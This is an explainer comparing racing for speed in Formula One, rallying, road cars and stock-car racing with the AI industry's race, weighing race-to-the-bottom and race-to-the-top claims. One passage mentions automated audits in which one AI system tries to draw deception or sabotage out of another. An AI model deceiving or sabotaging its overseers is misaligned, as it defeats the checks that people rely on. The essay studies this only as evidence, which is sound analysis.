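# Do races to build faster technologies make them safer or less safe? Formula One, aviation and firearms compared with AI

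## What it means for a race to make a technology safer

A technology race is a rivalry that rewards being faster or earlier than others. The reward may be a trophy, a market or an advantage in war. Racing teams, steamboat captains, aircraft makers and gunsmiths have all competed this way. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now compete this way to build the most capable general-purpose AI models. People disagree about whether the AI race makes AI more or less dangerous, and both sides often cite earlier races, especially those involving cars.

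Some people see a race to the bottom, in which rivals weaken safety because whoever spends time or money on it falls behind. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn argue a version of this in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. They claim that as more firms join the race to build human-level AI, each shifts resources from safety to speed, and none can easily slow down alone even if all would prefer a slower race. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies described the same pressure and asked the US government to support tools for slowing the whole field together.

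The other camp sees a race to the top, in which rivals improve safety because customers, staff or regulators reward it. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the company has aimed from the beginning to show that a firm can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and so to get AI companies to compete on safety.

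Both claims can be true, because a company might compete hard on the kinds of safety its customers notice and skimp on the rest. Amodei grants in the same essay that commercial incentives can also start a race to the bottom, and he now wants the whole industry to slow down.

In the interview behind Goldman Sachs' *Nvidia CEO Huang urges faster AI development to make it safer*, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted AI development to go as fast as possible because "safety requires technology". He observed that cars are much safer than they used to be because the technology advanced. This sounds like the race to the top, but it is an argument about progress rather than rivalry. It supports racing only if racing brings progress sooner and that progress protects people.

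*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, takes the position that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who thinks it does in a particular setting has to show that it does there. This seems the right starting point. For the older races, it means specifying what sort of race each one was and what "safer" means.

### Sport, markets and arms races

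In a sporting contest, the competitors accept common rules, and an organiser can change those rules for everyone at once and exclude anyone who breaks them. The organiser can therefore make every team strengthen its car for safety without any team losing a place, whereas a team that did so alone would lose time if its car got heavier.

In a market race, sellers compete for buyers. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, an investment the leading developers can recover only by outpacing competitors. But coming second in a market often pays well. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions whether anyone "won" the race for electricity, cars or computers. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich, but Toyota and Tesla now matter as much as the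 companies Benz and Ford founded, and every developed country has cars.

Markets range from having a strong rule-maker to having almost none. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that drug companies, like AI companies, gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. It attributes this to regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces, which make a drug company bear much of the cost of its own safety failures. If that is right, we can conclude little about safety from the fact that sellers are racing unless we also know what a failure costs them.

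In an arms race, Katja Grace explained in Time, enemies both spend more on weapons and neither gains on the other, yet whichever side stops will lose. Scholars of war often define the term more narrowly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires rivals to raise military spending abnormally fast under pressure from each other, by more than 10 percent a year where 4 to 5 percent is normal. Scharre found no AI arms race by that definition in 2021, since AI research took up roughly 0.7 percent of the US defence budget. He still worried about military rivalry in AI, because no authority stands above rival states to make them all test their systems properly.

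The contest over AI is a market race between companies, and many politicians also treat it as an arms race between the United States and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that a national rush to be first would weaken both safety practices and their regulation. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think AI development is not really a race, because it has no finish line and followers copy leaders quickly. They expect ordinary market pressure to leave developers time to test their systems, if only to avoid liability, and they blame the arms-race attitude for upsetting that balance. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn disagree, because they think competition between firms is dangerous enough by itself when being first is worth so much.

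### Safer by which measure, and for whom

The rate of harm is the number of deaths or injuries per unit of use: per race start, per flight, per mile. Total harm is the number of deaths or injuries in a period. The two are related by simple multiplication:

total harm = rate of harm × amount of use

A race can change both the risk of each use and the number of uses, because competition tends to make a technology better, cheaper and more popular. For example, a hypothetical vehicle might make 1 million trips in its first year, with 100 deaths. After ten years of competition, it might make 4 million trips a year with 200 deaths, which is twice as many deaths a year but half as many per trip.

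| | First year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1 million | 4 million |
| Passengers killed | 80 | 60 |
| Pedestrians killed | 20 | 140 |
| All deaths | 100 | 200 |
| Deaths per million trips | 100 | 50 |

The rate of harm has halved, but total harm has doubled. A traveller deciding whether to board should care about the rate, but a government judging whether the race was good for the country should also weigh the total harm against the value of the extra 3 million trips.

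In the middle rows, passenger deaths per million trips fell from 80 to 15, while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 35. Pedestrians are bystanders, people a technology can harm even though they don't build, operate or buy it. In this example, the manufacturers made the vehicle much safer for customers but more dangerous for bystanders, and the overall rate doesn't show this. So it is worth assessing safety separately for operators (drivers, pilots), customers (passengers) and bystanders. Weapons add a fourth group, the intended targets, who are in more danger when the weapon works better.

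*Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026) reports an interview in which Huang said that people once saw cars as killers of children, until society adapted by adding sidewalks and crosswalks and stopping children from playing in the street. Some of that safety came from building things, but some came from bystanders giving up a place where they used to play. A count of deaths would include the gain in safety but not that loss.

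The choice of unit can mislead too, particularly in races for speed. If a train doubles its speed and deaths per hour of travel stay the same, deaths per mile fall by half. A passenger making a fixed journey is then safer, but a driver working a fixed shift faces the same risk as before.

### Why a fall in deaths does not settle the question

The claim that a race made a technology safer means that fewer people were harmed than would have been if the same technology had developed under weaker rivalry. We can't observe that alternative history, so even a steady fall in our chosen measure of harm throughout a race doesn't by itself show that the race caused it.

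There is strong reason to expect harm per use to fall even without a race. Scharre points out that new technologies are unusually accident-prone, partly because engineers can't know the accident rate of something they are still developing. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) uses the term "break-in period" for this stage. Designers then fix the faults that appear in use, and operators learn what not to do. Most of this would happen with a single builder, though perhaps more slowly. A falling death rate is therefore compatible with a race that caused the fall, had no effect on it, or slowed it.

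The same problem affects a recent argument about alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models gave companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. The main evidence is that misalignment scores fell during 2025 while models grew more capable. The scores come from an automated audit in which one AI system tries to draw deception or sabotage out of another and a third grades the result. Rinehart's mechanism is plausible, but the falling scores don't show whether rivalry was responsible, since a lone developer would also have learned from its mistakes. Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies find safety through trial and correction. That process requires trials, but it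 is disputed whether it also requires competition.

People can just as easily conclude wrongly that a race made a technology less safe, when deaths may have risen simply because more people were using it.

Better evidence would come from cases where competition became more or less intense while the technology, the safety rules and the users stayed roughly the same. Governments occasionally create something close to this, as the United States did when it let airlines compete on price from 1978. The accident rate after such a change has to be compared with the earlier trend, not just the earlier level, because a rate that was already falling would probably have kept falling without the change.

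Comparing rivals in the same race who chose differently also helps. Scharre gives the example of the Cold War submarine fleets. The Soviet and later Russian fleet had a much higher accident rate than the American one, whose very low rate Scharre attributes to rigorous procedures such as the Navy's SUBSAFE programme. So intense military rivalry did not force every navy to accept frequent accidents. This evidence is limited because the two countries also differed in wealth and industry, and we don't know how either fleet would have fared without an enemy to keep up with. Such a comparison can show how safe a careful competitor can be under the pressure of a race, but it can't measure how that pressure affects safety.

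### Four ways a race can act on safety

The same engineering can serve speed and safety. A driver with better brakes can brake later and lap faster, and can also stop before hitting something. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, applies this idea to AI, writing that the fastest racing car is useless if its brakes don't work. Motorsport's governing body, the FIA, says that early racing drivers popularised the rear-view mirror because they wanted a competitive advantage. It also credits racing drivers with being the first to take seat belts seriously, but concedes that disc brakes came from aeronautics. According to The Irish Times' *Amazon F1 data mining becomes a proving ground for other industries* (2026), racing teams, above all Jaguar, perfected disc brakes for cars in the 1950s. The FIA has an obvious interest in crediting racing, and racers' early use of a device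 doesn't show that road cars would have gone without it. The overlap between speed and safety is also limited, because plenty of safety equipment adds weight and no speed.

Buyers can reward safety, and the race-to-the-top claim depends mainly on their doing so. This works only if they can tell a safe product from an unsafe one before something goes wrong, and if they are the people the safety protects. An airline passenger has a reason to pay more for a safe aircraft, but much less reason to pay to protect people who live under the flight path.

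Rivals can also cut testing, because tests take time and finding a fault adds more. The clearest example in Scharre's article is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under "schedule pressures", the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. In April 2000 vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. But the pressure that the programme's manager described came from a funding deadline, not a competitor, so the Osprey is evidence about haste and not directly about rivalry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) comes closer to direct evidence, as players who were trailing leaned more towards the unsafe option.

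Finally, visible accidents can lead to rules that bind every competitor. Trading firms compete to buy and sell in milliseconds, and their automated systems have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices move sharply within moments. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too quickly. This depends on an accident large enough to notice but small enough to recover from, and on a rule-maker with power over all the competitors. Scharre finds that rival states lack such a rule-maker. It also depends on someone bearing the harm from the accident. Circuit breakers work by pausing the competition, so it would be odd to count them as a benefit of competing on speed, even though nobody would have needed them without that competition.

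## Formula One: faster cars and fewer deaths

Formula One is the highest class of single-seater motor racing, and its World Championship began in 1950. The "formula" is a set of rules that every car must meet. Few races to build faster technology have had a stronger rule-maker than the FIA, which writes those rules and inspects the circuits.

Formula One cars have become faster. Giuseppe Farina won the 1950 Italian Grand Prix at Monza at an average of about 177 km/h. Peter Gethin won there at 243 km/h in 1971, and Michael Schumacher at 248 km/h in 2003, by which time the track's owners had added chicanes, tight bends that slow the cars down. Far fewer drivers die now than in Farina's or Gethin's day. But most of the gain in average speed at Monza came before the fall in deaths, which complicates the use of Formula One as evidence that racing makes machines safer.

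### Who died, and when

Thirty-three drivers have died after crashes in practice, qualifying or races at World Championship meetings, including some who died of their injuries later. This count excludes marshals, spectators and 19 other drivers who died in Formula One cars, six while testing and 13 at non-championship or historic events. Seven of the 33 died at the Indianapolis 500, which counted towards the championship from 1950 to 1960 but ran under American rules. Only one regular Formula One driver entered it in those years.

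| Decade | Championship races | Driver deaths | Deaths per 100 races | Same, without the Indianapolis 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 84 | 11 | 13.1 | 5.4 |
| 1960s | 100 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 1970s | 144 | 9 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1980s | 156 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1990s | 162 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2000s | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010s | 198 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2020 to November 2026 | 153 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding Indianapolis, deaths per race were no lower in the 1970s than in the 1950s. The counts are small (four deaths in the 1950s, eight in the 1960s and nine in the 1970s), so the apparent rise in the 1960s may be chance. Thirty years of experience brought no clear improvement, but around 1980 the rate dropped by about four fifths and stayed down.

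The 1970s look slightly safer when deaths are measured against the distance raced. Cars raced 483,000 km in the 1960s (F1technical, *F1 rules and stats 1960-1969*), 759,000 km in the 1970s (*F1 rules and stats 1970-1979*) and 854,000 km in the 1990s (*F1 rules and stats 1990-1999*). The site's counts of driver deaths for the 1960s and 1970s are far too low, so only its distances are useful here. Six drivers died in the races themselves in the 1960s, five in the 1970s and one in the 1990s, or about 12, 7 and 1 deaths per million kilometres.

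Technologies usually become safer during their break-in period, but for a long time these gains seem to have been small in Formula One, presumably because designers kept changing the cars and used much of what they learned to make them faster.

Much of Formula One's improvement in safety came before the reforms that followed the 1994 race weekend at Imola in Italy, although people often date modern safety from that weekend. Roland Ratzenberger died there on 30 April and Ayrton Senna on 1 May. Formula One had by then gone 185 races since June 1982 without a driver's death at a championship meeting, but Elio de Angelis had died in testing in 1986. After Imola, it held 360 races before another driver had a fatal crash at a championship race. Jules Bianchi crashed in Japan on 5 October 2014 and died the following July.

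Marshals still died during the long gap after Imola. Loose wheels killed marshals in Italy in 2000 and Australia in 2001, and a recovery vehicle ran over and killed a third in Canada in 2013. Accidents in the early decades were far worse for spectators. When Wolfgang von Trips crashed at Monza in 1961, he and 15 spectators died. That one accident killed almost twice as many spectators as the number of drivers who died at championship meetings in the whole decade. Three months earlier, Giulio Cabianca was unable to stop while testing at Modena and drove through an open gate onto a public road, where he and three other people died.

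Injuries to drivers fell too. For *A Comprehensive Review of Post-traumatic Injuries Among Formula 1 Drivers* (2025), Braithwaite, Geffken and colleagues searched public records on 865 drivers from 1950 to 2023 and found 264 injuries. Injuries and deaths per year both declined significantly, even though the season grew from 7 races to 22, so the decline per race must have been steeper. The researchers credit safety rules but didn't test the effect of any particular rule.

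### Drivers, circuits and a doctor

Jackie Stewart, a Scottish driver who went on to win three world titles, crashed in the rain at Spa-Francorchamps in Belgium in 1966. He lay trapped in his car, soaked in fuel, until other drivers freed him with borrowed tools. He then campaigned for barriers, seat belts and proper medical care. Circuit owners didn't want to pay for this, and many people in the sport thought danger was part of its appeal. The Open University attributes some of the later progress to changing ideas of masculinity, which weakened resistance to protecting drivers. This explanation is hard to test but plausible, because most of what Stewart wanted needed no new technology.

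A driver who refused alone to race at a dangerous circuit would have lost points to the drivers who raced. Stewart persuaded the drivers to refuse together, and their boycott forced the cancellation of the 1969 Belgian Grand Prix at Spa. Formula One returned to Spa in 1970 but did not race there again until 1983, after the track had been rebuilt and made much shorter.

The drivers were right to target the Nürburgring in Germany and Spa. Of the 12 drivers who died at championship meetings outside Indianapolis before 1970, five died at the Nürburgring and two at Spa. Those two circuits had held only 33 of the 173 races, so their rate was about 21 deaths per 100 races, compared with under 4 everywhere else.

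Avoiding the worst circuits was not enough. At the other tracks, deaths per 100 races rose from 3.6 in the 1950s and 1960s to 6.6 in the 1970s. These rates are based on five and nine deaths, so the increase may be chance. But a real increase would make sense, because wings and slick tyres let drivers take corners faster. F1technical dates the first wings to 1967 and slick tyres to 1971.

Collective action could also fail. At Montjuïc Park in Barcelona in 1975, drivers at first refused to practise because workers had bolted the barriers together badly. Under pressure from the organisers, most raced anyway, and a car went over a barrier and killed several people.

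In 1978 Bernie Ecclestone, the sport's commercial boss and head of the teams' association, improved medical care by hiring the neurosurgeon Sid Watkins as Formula One's first full-time doctor. Circuits had limited medical facilities, and some organisers resented hearing this from an outsider. Watkins pushed for better medical centres and for a fast car to carry him and an anaesthetist to crashes. There was plenty of room for better care to help, since at least eight of the 28 drivers who died at championship meetings before 1980 had survived for a day or more after their crashes.

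Teams had little reason to resist better medical care, because it didn't slow their cars, but progress still took time. *Analysis of spine motion during prehospital extrication procedures in motorsport* traces the FIA's investment in professional trackside rescue to the botched rescues of the drivers Philippe Streiff and Emanuele Pirro in 1989. The British Grand Prix reportedly had 40 medical staff in 1996 and had 123 in 2024.

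### A chassis built for speed

The carbon-fibre chassis is the best evidence that racing itself can produce safety. McLaren introduced it in 1981 in its MP4/1. The car's designer, John Barnard, wanted a chassis narrow enough to leave room for air to flow under the car but still stiff, and an aluminium one couldn't be both. Rivals suspected that carbon fibre would shatter in a crash, but at Monza that year John Watson walked away from a crash that tore the engine off his MP4/1. Within a few years every serious team had copied the idea for the sake of speed, and their drivers were better protected as a result.

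But designers can use carbon fibre to build either a lighter chassis with the old strength or a stronger one at the old weight, and competition by itself rewards lightness. The FIA's minimum weight for the whole car removed much of that reward, because a team gains little by leaving out protective structure. From 1985 each design also had to pass a frontal crash test. According to F1technical, the FIA added a side-impact test in 1995 and raised the speed of the frontal test from 11 to 13 metres per second by 1999. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so the nose had to absorb about 40 percent more energy per kilogram. By 2025 a car had to pass nearly 20 impact tests.

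Making the cars safer took both competition and regulation. Teams found the material by competing, and the rule-maker's tests made sure that they used enough of its strength to protect the driver.

Some protective equipment spread even though no rule required it and it did not make drivers faster. Dan Gurney wore Formula One's first full-face helmet at the 1968 German Grand Prix, and other drivers quickly copied him. The helmet protected the driver who chose to wear it and barely affected his lap times.

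### Rules that made the cars slower

After Imola, the FIA changed the cars, the circuits and the pit lane within months. Some team owners, notably Benetton's Flavio Briatore, objected that redesigning cars in a few weeks was itself dangerous, and several teams sat out a practice session in Spain in protest.

Much of what the FIA imposed was simply lower speed. The physics explains why that works so well. If a car hits a barrier at speed *v* and stops over a distance *d*, its average deceleration is:

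deceleration = v² / 2d

A car that hits a barrier at 50 metres per second (180 km/h) and stops within one metre decelerates at an average of about 127 times the acceleration of gravity (127 g). If a tyre wall and a crushable nose together extend the stopping distance to two metres, the average falls to 64 g. Slowing the car by 10 percent before impact reduces the deceleration by 19 percent for any given stopping distance.

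The FIA both slowed the cars and changed the circuits. *Legacy of Safety* (2024), the FIA's own account of the reforms, says it used computer analysis to identify 27 high-risk corners. Slowing the cars took 15 of them off the list, and by 1996 work on the circuits had cut the number to two. If the FIA's calculations were sound, slowing the cars alone was enough to take more than half of the corners out of the high-risk category.

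F1technical lists the changes that slowed the cars. In 1994 the FIA reduced downforce, the aerodynamic pressure that holds a car to the road in corners, by shrinking parts of the front wing and the diffuser at the back. It also made teams fix a 10 mm block under the floor, which forced the cars to run higher. In 1995 it cut engine size from 3.5 to 3.0 litres. In 1998 it narrowed the cars by 20 cm and replaced smooth tyres with grooved ones to reduce cornering speeds. The FIA had to keep adding such rules because engineers win back lost speed, often within a season or two. No team fell behind its rivals because of these rules, since they slowed everyone.

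Rule-makers can also create dangers. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, Formula One banned refuelling during races in 1984, but then let teams refuel in the pit lane for 16 seasons, from 1994 until it banned the practice again in 2010. *Psychiatric risk factors in Formula One* warns that policies meant to boost the sport may not serve drivers' welfare, and mentions the 2022 redesign, which let cars run closer together so they could overtake more.

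The 2026 rules caused a new problem by producing cars whose speed depends heavily on how much charge is left in the battery. At that year's Japanese Grand Prix, Oliver Bearman was using extra electrical power at about 190 mph when he came up behind Franco Colapinto, whose car was low on charge and travelling about 30 mph slower. Bearman swerved and hit the barrier. He said in Formula 1's *Bearman reacts to 50G crash during Japanese Grand Prix* that the drivers had warned the FIA about the problem as a group. Autosport reported that the FIA had wanted more data before changing the energy rules.

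After Bearman's crash, the FIA changed the rules in time for the next race. Such changes normally need the agreement of teams and engine makers, but the FIA can act alone on urgent safety grounds, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Repeat of Bearman's high-speed crash to be 'avoided'*. Bearman came away limping. The FIA was able to learn from the crash with little harm done, but it could have avoided even that harm by listening to the drivers.

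### The neck restraint, the virtual safety car and the halo

Three later devices came from the FIA rather than from any team's search for speed, and each met a different amount of resistance.

The HANS (head and neck support) device is a collar that sits on the driver's shoulders under the belts, with straps to the helmet. In a frontal crash, the belts stop the body but the head keeps moving, which can fracture the base of the skull. Ratzenberger died of that injury. The American engineer Robert Hubbard developed the device in the 1980s, but Formula One didn't make it compulsory until 2003. Early versions were bulky, and several drivers still complained of discomfort in 2003. However, teams had left the problem alone for years, even though they would redesign a wing to gain a tenth of a second.

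In *Designing Protective Systems and Selecting Materials for Motorsport Safety Through Biomechanical Evidence*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 studies and identified head and neck protection as one of the areas with the most direct evidence. Braithwaite and colleagues found no significant trend in neck injuries over the decades, but there were only ten such injuries in 73 years, so they were very unlikely to detect one.

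Formula One introduced the virtual safety car after Bianchi's accident in 2014, when he left a wet track and hit a recovery vehicle that was removing another car. Marshals were already waving yellow flags, which require drivers to slow down but leave each of them to judge by how much. A driver who slows more than the others loses time. Since 2015, the virtual safety car has let race officials set a minimum lap time for everyone at once. The change met little opposition because drivers no longer lose places by being cautious.

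The halo is a titanium bar around the cockpit that protects the driver's head. Many drivers disliked it at first, and Niki Lauda, a former champion, said it spoiled the essence of racing cars. Others feared it would trap a driver in a burning car. The FIA tried a transparent screen instead, but Sebastian Vettel gave up after one lap because it blurred his vision. The FIA then made the halo compulsory from 2018. It had simulated 40 past incidents and estimated that the device would raise a driver's chance of survival by 17 percent. The halo weighs about 9 kg, and approved outside suppliers make it to the same specification for every car.

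Some critics of the halo changed their minds. Romain Grosjean had opposed it before he crashed through a steel barrier in Bahrain in 2020. The halo pushed the barrier away from his head, and he climbed out of the fire largely unaided. Helmut Koinigg died in a similar crash in 1974. Drivers or commentators have also credited the halo with saving Charles Leclerc in 2018, Lewis Hamilton in 2021 and Zhou Guanyu in 2022.

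We can't know that all four would have died. If they had, Formula One would have had about two deaths per 100 races since 2018, which is worse than in the 1980s. Even if only one or two would have died, the crashes are clearly still violent enough to kill, and modern racing looks safe largely because drivers are protected when they crash.

### Too few deaths for firm statistics

Belgaid (2024), in *Statistical Analysis of the Impact of FIA Regulations on Safety, Racing Dynamics*, tried to measure whether the rules reduced deaths by comparing the number of new regulations with driver deaths per race in each season from 1990 to 2023. He found no significant relationship (p = 0.571), and the number of new rules explained about 1 percent of the variation. Adding the number of teams, car weight and other factors explained more of the variation, but these were so closely correlated that the model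 couldn't separate their effects. A model designed for counts of rare events was not much better.

This isn't good evidence that the rules failed. Only three drivers died from accidents at championship races in those 34 seasons. The accidents happened in 1994 and 2014, so the other 32 seasons had no fatal ones. Counting regulations also gives a rule requiring larger mirrors the same weight as one requiring a crash test. The FIA writes many of its rules after deaths, so a bad season tends to bring more rules, which could hide a real benefit. Belgaid acknowledges most of these limits. He also suggests that rules may work after a delay, because the correlation was stronger at lags of 20 to 25 seasons, but with only 34 seasons of data that is close to guesswork.

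Deaths are now too rare for even better statistics to show whether a new safety device works. Since Imola there has been one fatal driver accident in 620 championship races. At 24 races a year, that is one every 26 years. If a new device halved the risk, researchers would have to wait generations to see the effect in the number of deaths. Drivers may also have offset some of the protection by taking more risks, according to estimates by the economist Joel Potter.

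The case for the rules therefore rests on physics, crash tests and accidents in which we can see what the device did. I would also count the size of the fall in deaths. At the rate of the first three decades, even excluding Indianapolis, about 56 drivers would have died at championship races since 1980, but five did. Luck can't plausibly explain that difference, though we can't tell from it how much credit belongs to chassis, circuits, doctors and rules.

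### Le Mans and Group B: when speed outran the rules

Other branches of motorsport had the same rivalry, but their rules were weaker or came later. The worst accident happened at the 24-hour race at Le Mans in France in 1955. Mike Hawthorn braked his Jaguar sharply to enter the pits, which had no barrier between them and the track. An Austin-Healey swerved around him into the path of Pierre Levegh's Mercedes, which took off, hit the bank in front of the crowd and broke apart. Levegh and 83 spectators died, many more than the total number of drivers who have died in Formula One cars.

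The Jaguar's disc brakes could stop it much faster than the Mercedes behind it could stop with drum brakes, so a safety technology on one car made the following car more likely to hit something. The larger failure was the circuit, which dated from 1923, when cars typically reached about 100 km/h. By 1955 the fastest could exceed 270 km/h. Competitors could not have widened the track and had little reason to think about the safety of the grandstand.

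Governments acted where the sport had not. France, Germany and Spain temporarily banned motorsport events, Switzerland banned circuit racing, and other countries altered their courses. Even so, two years later an accident in the Mille Miglia, a race on Italian public roads, killed 12 people, including five children, and ended the event in that form.

Group B was a class of rally car that ran from 1982 to 1986. High speed was, if anything, more dangerous in rallying than on a circuit. *Preventable fatal injury during rally race* explains that rallying's timed stages run on winding, rough roads without road safety equipment. The FIA's sporting arm nevertheless let manufacturers use light composite bodies and powerful turbocharged engines, and required them to build only 200 examples of a car. Within four years the leading cars went from roughly 350 horsepower to about 500, while spectators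 still stood at the edge of the road.

In March 1986, a driver in Portugal lost control of a Ford and hit the crowd, killing three people and injuring more than 30. In May, Henri Toivonen and his co-driver Sergio Cresto died in Corsica when their Lancia left the road and burned. The governing body announced almost at once that it would ban Group B starting the following season.

A rule-maker with the power to stop a race may still wait until people die. The organisation that was requiring crash tests in Formula One let rally cars become too fast for their roads while manufacturers were enjoying the contest.

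### What reached the road

The larger claim for racing is that it makes ordinary cars safer. In *Racing toward safety*, Groenewald (2025), the FIA's head of automobile mobility, calls motorsport a laboratory for road safety. He writes that many technologies from the track have reached ordinary cars, but he doesn't name one.

His most detailed example of a life-saving device is the seat belt, and his account of it does not involve racing. In the 1980s only about 14 percent of Americans wore one. Car makers were slow to promote belts because they feared buyers would think the cars were unsafe. Evidence and laws raised use above 90 percent. Volvo fitted three-point belts to its road cars in 1959, and Formula One did not make its six-point harness compulsory until 1972, although the FIA has credited racing drivers with being the first to take belts seriously.

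The medical review *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that deaths in motor vehicle collisions fell from 26.9 per 100,000 people in 1972 to 11.1 in 2014. It credits seat belts, airbags, driver assistance, collapsible steering columns, shatter-resistant glass and drink-driving laws, but does not list racing. The main protections on the road have other origins, though racing may still have contributed, since engineers move between jobs and brakes and tyres improved both on the track and on the road.

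Many Formula One safety measures don't suit road cars. Racing drivers expect to crash one day, and they wear helmets and tight harnesses and sit in seats moulded to their bodies. Most people wouldn't accept these measures for everyday trips. The halo solves a problem that cars with roofs don't have, and a carbon-fibre chassis is still too expensive for most buyers. Racing also offers no lessons on protecting pedestrians, because there are none on the track.

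The FIA's more important contribution was probably its support for Euro NCAP, a programme that crashes new cars and publishes star ratings. After Imola, the FIA's president, Max Mosley, took up crash testing for road cars as well, and he became Euro NCAP's first chairman. European governments and consumer groups also supported the programme. When the first results appeared in 1997, manufacturers complained that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Volvo earned four a few months later. The Rover 100 got one star, its sales collapsed and Rover stopped making it within the year.

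Competition made cars safer because buyers could finally compare the safety of different models before they had an accident. Manufacturers had competed for customers for decades with little interest in competing on safety, and they began to do so when an outside body, Euro NCAP, started rating it. They responded most to the ratings that mattered to buyers. Euro NCAP rated pedestrian protection separately, and manufacturers improved it much more slowly than protection for the people inside the car. In 2009 Euro NCAP included pedestrian protection in the overall star rating, so that manufacturers could no longer advertise five stars while neglecting pedestrians.

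## Stock-car racing: whether drivers trade safety for speed

A crash test measures how well a car protects its driver at a fixed speed, but a driver who knows the car is stronger may go faster. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risks because they are better protected, which cancels some or all of the protection. If racing drivers always compensated in full, helmets, harnesses and barriers could not have reduced the number of drivers hurt.

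In the theory described in *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (2014), a driver weighs the time saved by going faster against the expected harm from a crash, which is the chance of crashing multiplied by the harm a crash does. The driver speeds up until going any faster would add more expected harm than the time saved is worth. A seat belt reduces the harm a crash does, so the driver chooses to go faster. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) point out in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* that the theory doesn't predict how much faster. A driver might keep to the old speed and get the full safety benefit, or speed up so much as to be in more danger than before.

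### Peltzman's claim about car safety rules

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the best-known claim about risk compensation in 1975. In the 1960s the US government had required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate and found no benefit. He concluded that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that faster and more careless driving had killed more pedestrians and caused more non-fatal accidents.

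Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and choice of data. Other researchers had found that seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes, and Robertson argued that the evidence didn't support Peltzman's account of driver behavior. Later re-estimates mostly went against Peltzman too. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation but concluded that the devices' direct protection far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no compensation.

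Decades later, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He also said that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response. In fact, Robertson disputed the theory too, but safety depends on the size of the response.

Newer data from public roads have not settled the question. Winston and his co-authors studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, 271 of whom switched to a car with an airbag. Neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers were trading safety for quicker trips. But their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, and they had no record of how fast anyone drove.

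Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, used Israel's national records for 2018 to study speeding rather than crashes. They estimated that car models with systems that warn of danger received roughly 11 to 14 percent more speeding tickets than comparable models without them. The link held only for drivers prone to violations, whom the researchers identified by parking tickets. This link may partly reflect who buys such cars.

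Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think most of the field has a deeper problem with its methods. Police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash, so researchers who rely on them miss the crashes that a device or a careful driver prevented. Controlled tests involve no real danger, so people have no reason to change how they drive.

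### Why economists turned to NASCAR

NASCAR governs the main American stock-car championships, in which cars that look like ordinary road cars race mostly on oval tracks. It decides what safety equipment cars and drivers must have and publishes the results of every race. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), the economist Russell Sobel said that he and Todd Nesbit could in effect test how the same drivers responded to safer cars on the same tracks and in the same weather.

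Stock-car racing avoids many of the factors that complicate road data. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* mentions unworn seat belts, drunk drivers, bad weather, deer and the difference between a sports car and a pick-up truck. But the comparison is cleaner partly because NASCAR drivers are unusual. They are professionals who earn more by finishing ahead of others, so they have a stronger reason than most commuters to respond to added protection by driving faster. If even their risk-taking offsets only a small part of the safety gain, Peltzman's claim that ordinary drivers offset nearly all of it becomes harder to believe.

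### How many extra accidents cancel a safety device

The number of injuries depends on two things:

injuries = accidents × risk of injury per accident

Suppose drivers have 100 accidents in a season and each carries a 10 percent risk of injuring the driver. A new device halves that risk. Suppose also that every 100 accidents injure two people outside the cars, whom the device doesn't protect.

| | No device | Device, same driving | Device, 20% more accidents | Device, twice the accidents |
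|---|---|---|---|---|
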